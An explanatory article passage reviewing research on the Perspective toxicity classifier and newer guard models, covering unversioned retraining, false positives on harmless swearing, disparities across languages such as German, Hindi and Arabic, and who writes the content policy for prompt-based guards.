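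One of their criticisms is that Perspective scored text without its context, so an insult and a quotation of the insult could get the same score. The service also read only the first 501 characters of a message, which its documentation didn't mention. Researchers also used the toxicity score to measure things it was not designed for, such as political incivility. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 for incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

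Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving each version a number that researchers could cite. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old texts. In RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of half-sentences used to test language models, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%.

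The new scores may well have been more accurate, since slang changes and Jigsaw was trying to correct known biases. But when researchers copy an old model's score from an earlier paper and compare it with a new model's score from the current service, the new model can look safer even if the two write identical text. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the models in HELM, a widely used set of language model tests, the ranking changed.

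Hartmann and colleagues are most worried about developers using the same classifier to filter a language model's training data and to evaluate the finished model. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags harmless posts by gay people and misses politely worded racism. Filtering then removes the posts and leaves in the racism, so the model learns less about gay people's lives and may write polite racism. When the classifier evaluates the model, it detects few problems because it makes the same errors. This reasoning is sound, but the researchers say their case for this feedback loop rests on qualitative evidence and a literature review, so the size of the effect is unknown.

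They also credit Perspective with being free, fast and available in 18 languages. It was better than academic models at finding hate speech in realistic tests, although all of them, including Perspective, did poorly. Jigsaw published its own evidence of bias and held a public competition to reduce it, which few companies have done. Some of the criticism exists only because Perspective was easier to study than its competitors.

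Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that old results can still be checked. They want researchers to run any successor independently, with numbered versions and separate results for each language. None of the existing tools they considered meets all their requirements. Detoxify, a popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and so inherited its definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name developers use.

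### Harmless requests and other languages

Newer filters still flag harmless messages because of individual words. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote 18 harmless sentences with swear words, such as an excited announcement of a new job. Perspective flagged all 18, and GPT-3, a general language model given a few examples in its prompt, flagged 83%. The researchers chose most of the sentences because Perspective got them wrong, so the result shows a weakness in Perspective but doesn't measure its overall error rate.

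WildGuard's false alarms on harmless prompts that sounded dangerous suggest that the guard models which replaced such classifiers have a similar weakness. These prompts test whether a guard model wrongly flags words like "kill", so a model could do well on them and still wrongly flag identity terms or dialect.

Errors also differ between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. They also cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. If every language had the same threshold, German speakers would face more false alarms and Hindi speakers would face more abuse.

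Guard models have not closed the gap, as WildGuard's poor results in Arabic show. Even a guard built for many languages can lose more performance in some than in others when a developer changes its settings. Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode lowered its F1 on toxic prompts by 17 points in English and by 45 in Arabic. A developer who chose loose mode after testing only in English would not have seen the larger drop in Arabic.

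### Who writes the policy

Guard models that accept a written policy address some of these criticisms. Users can read the definition and dispute it, and a developer can allow swearing without collecting new labels. The guard can also take the conversation as input, so the policy can include different rules for quoting an insult and using it.

The experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that a policy of a sentence or two will not be enough. People who received only a short definition disagreed as much as those who gave their personal views. A language model would presumably fill the gaps in such a policy with whatever it had learned in training, including any bias against a dialect. Detailed rules leave fewer gaps but take a lot of work. In 2021, a whistleblower revealed that Facebook's guidelines for its moderators ran to 300 pages.

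Some rules also depend on facts that a filter doesn't have. A policy may permit a reclaimed slur between members of the group it once insulted, but a chatbot usually doesn't know who its user is. Asking would mean collecting sensitive information about the people most at risk if that information were misused.

Hartmann and colleagues point out that a written policy also moves the choice of definition to whoever writes the prompt. That could be an improvement if the writer consults the people the filter affects and publishes the result. But most users never see the prompt, and a developer can change it quickly. Unless developers record each version, editing one sentence can make old and new results as hard to compare as Jigsaw's retraining did.
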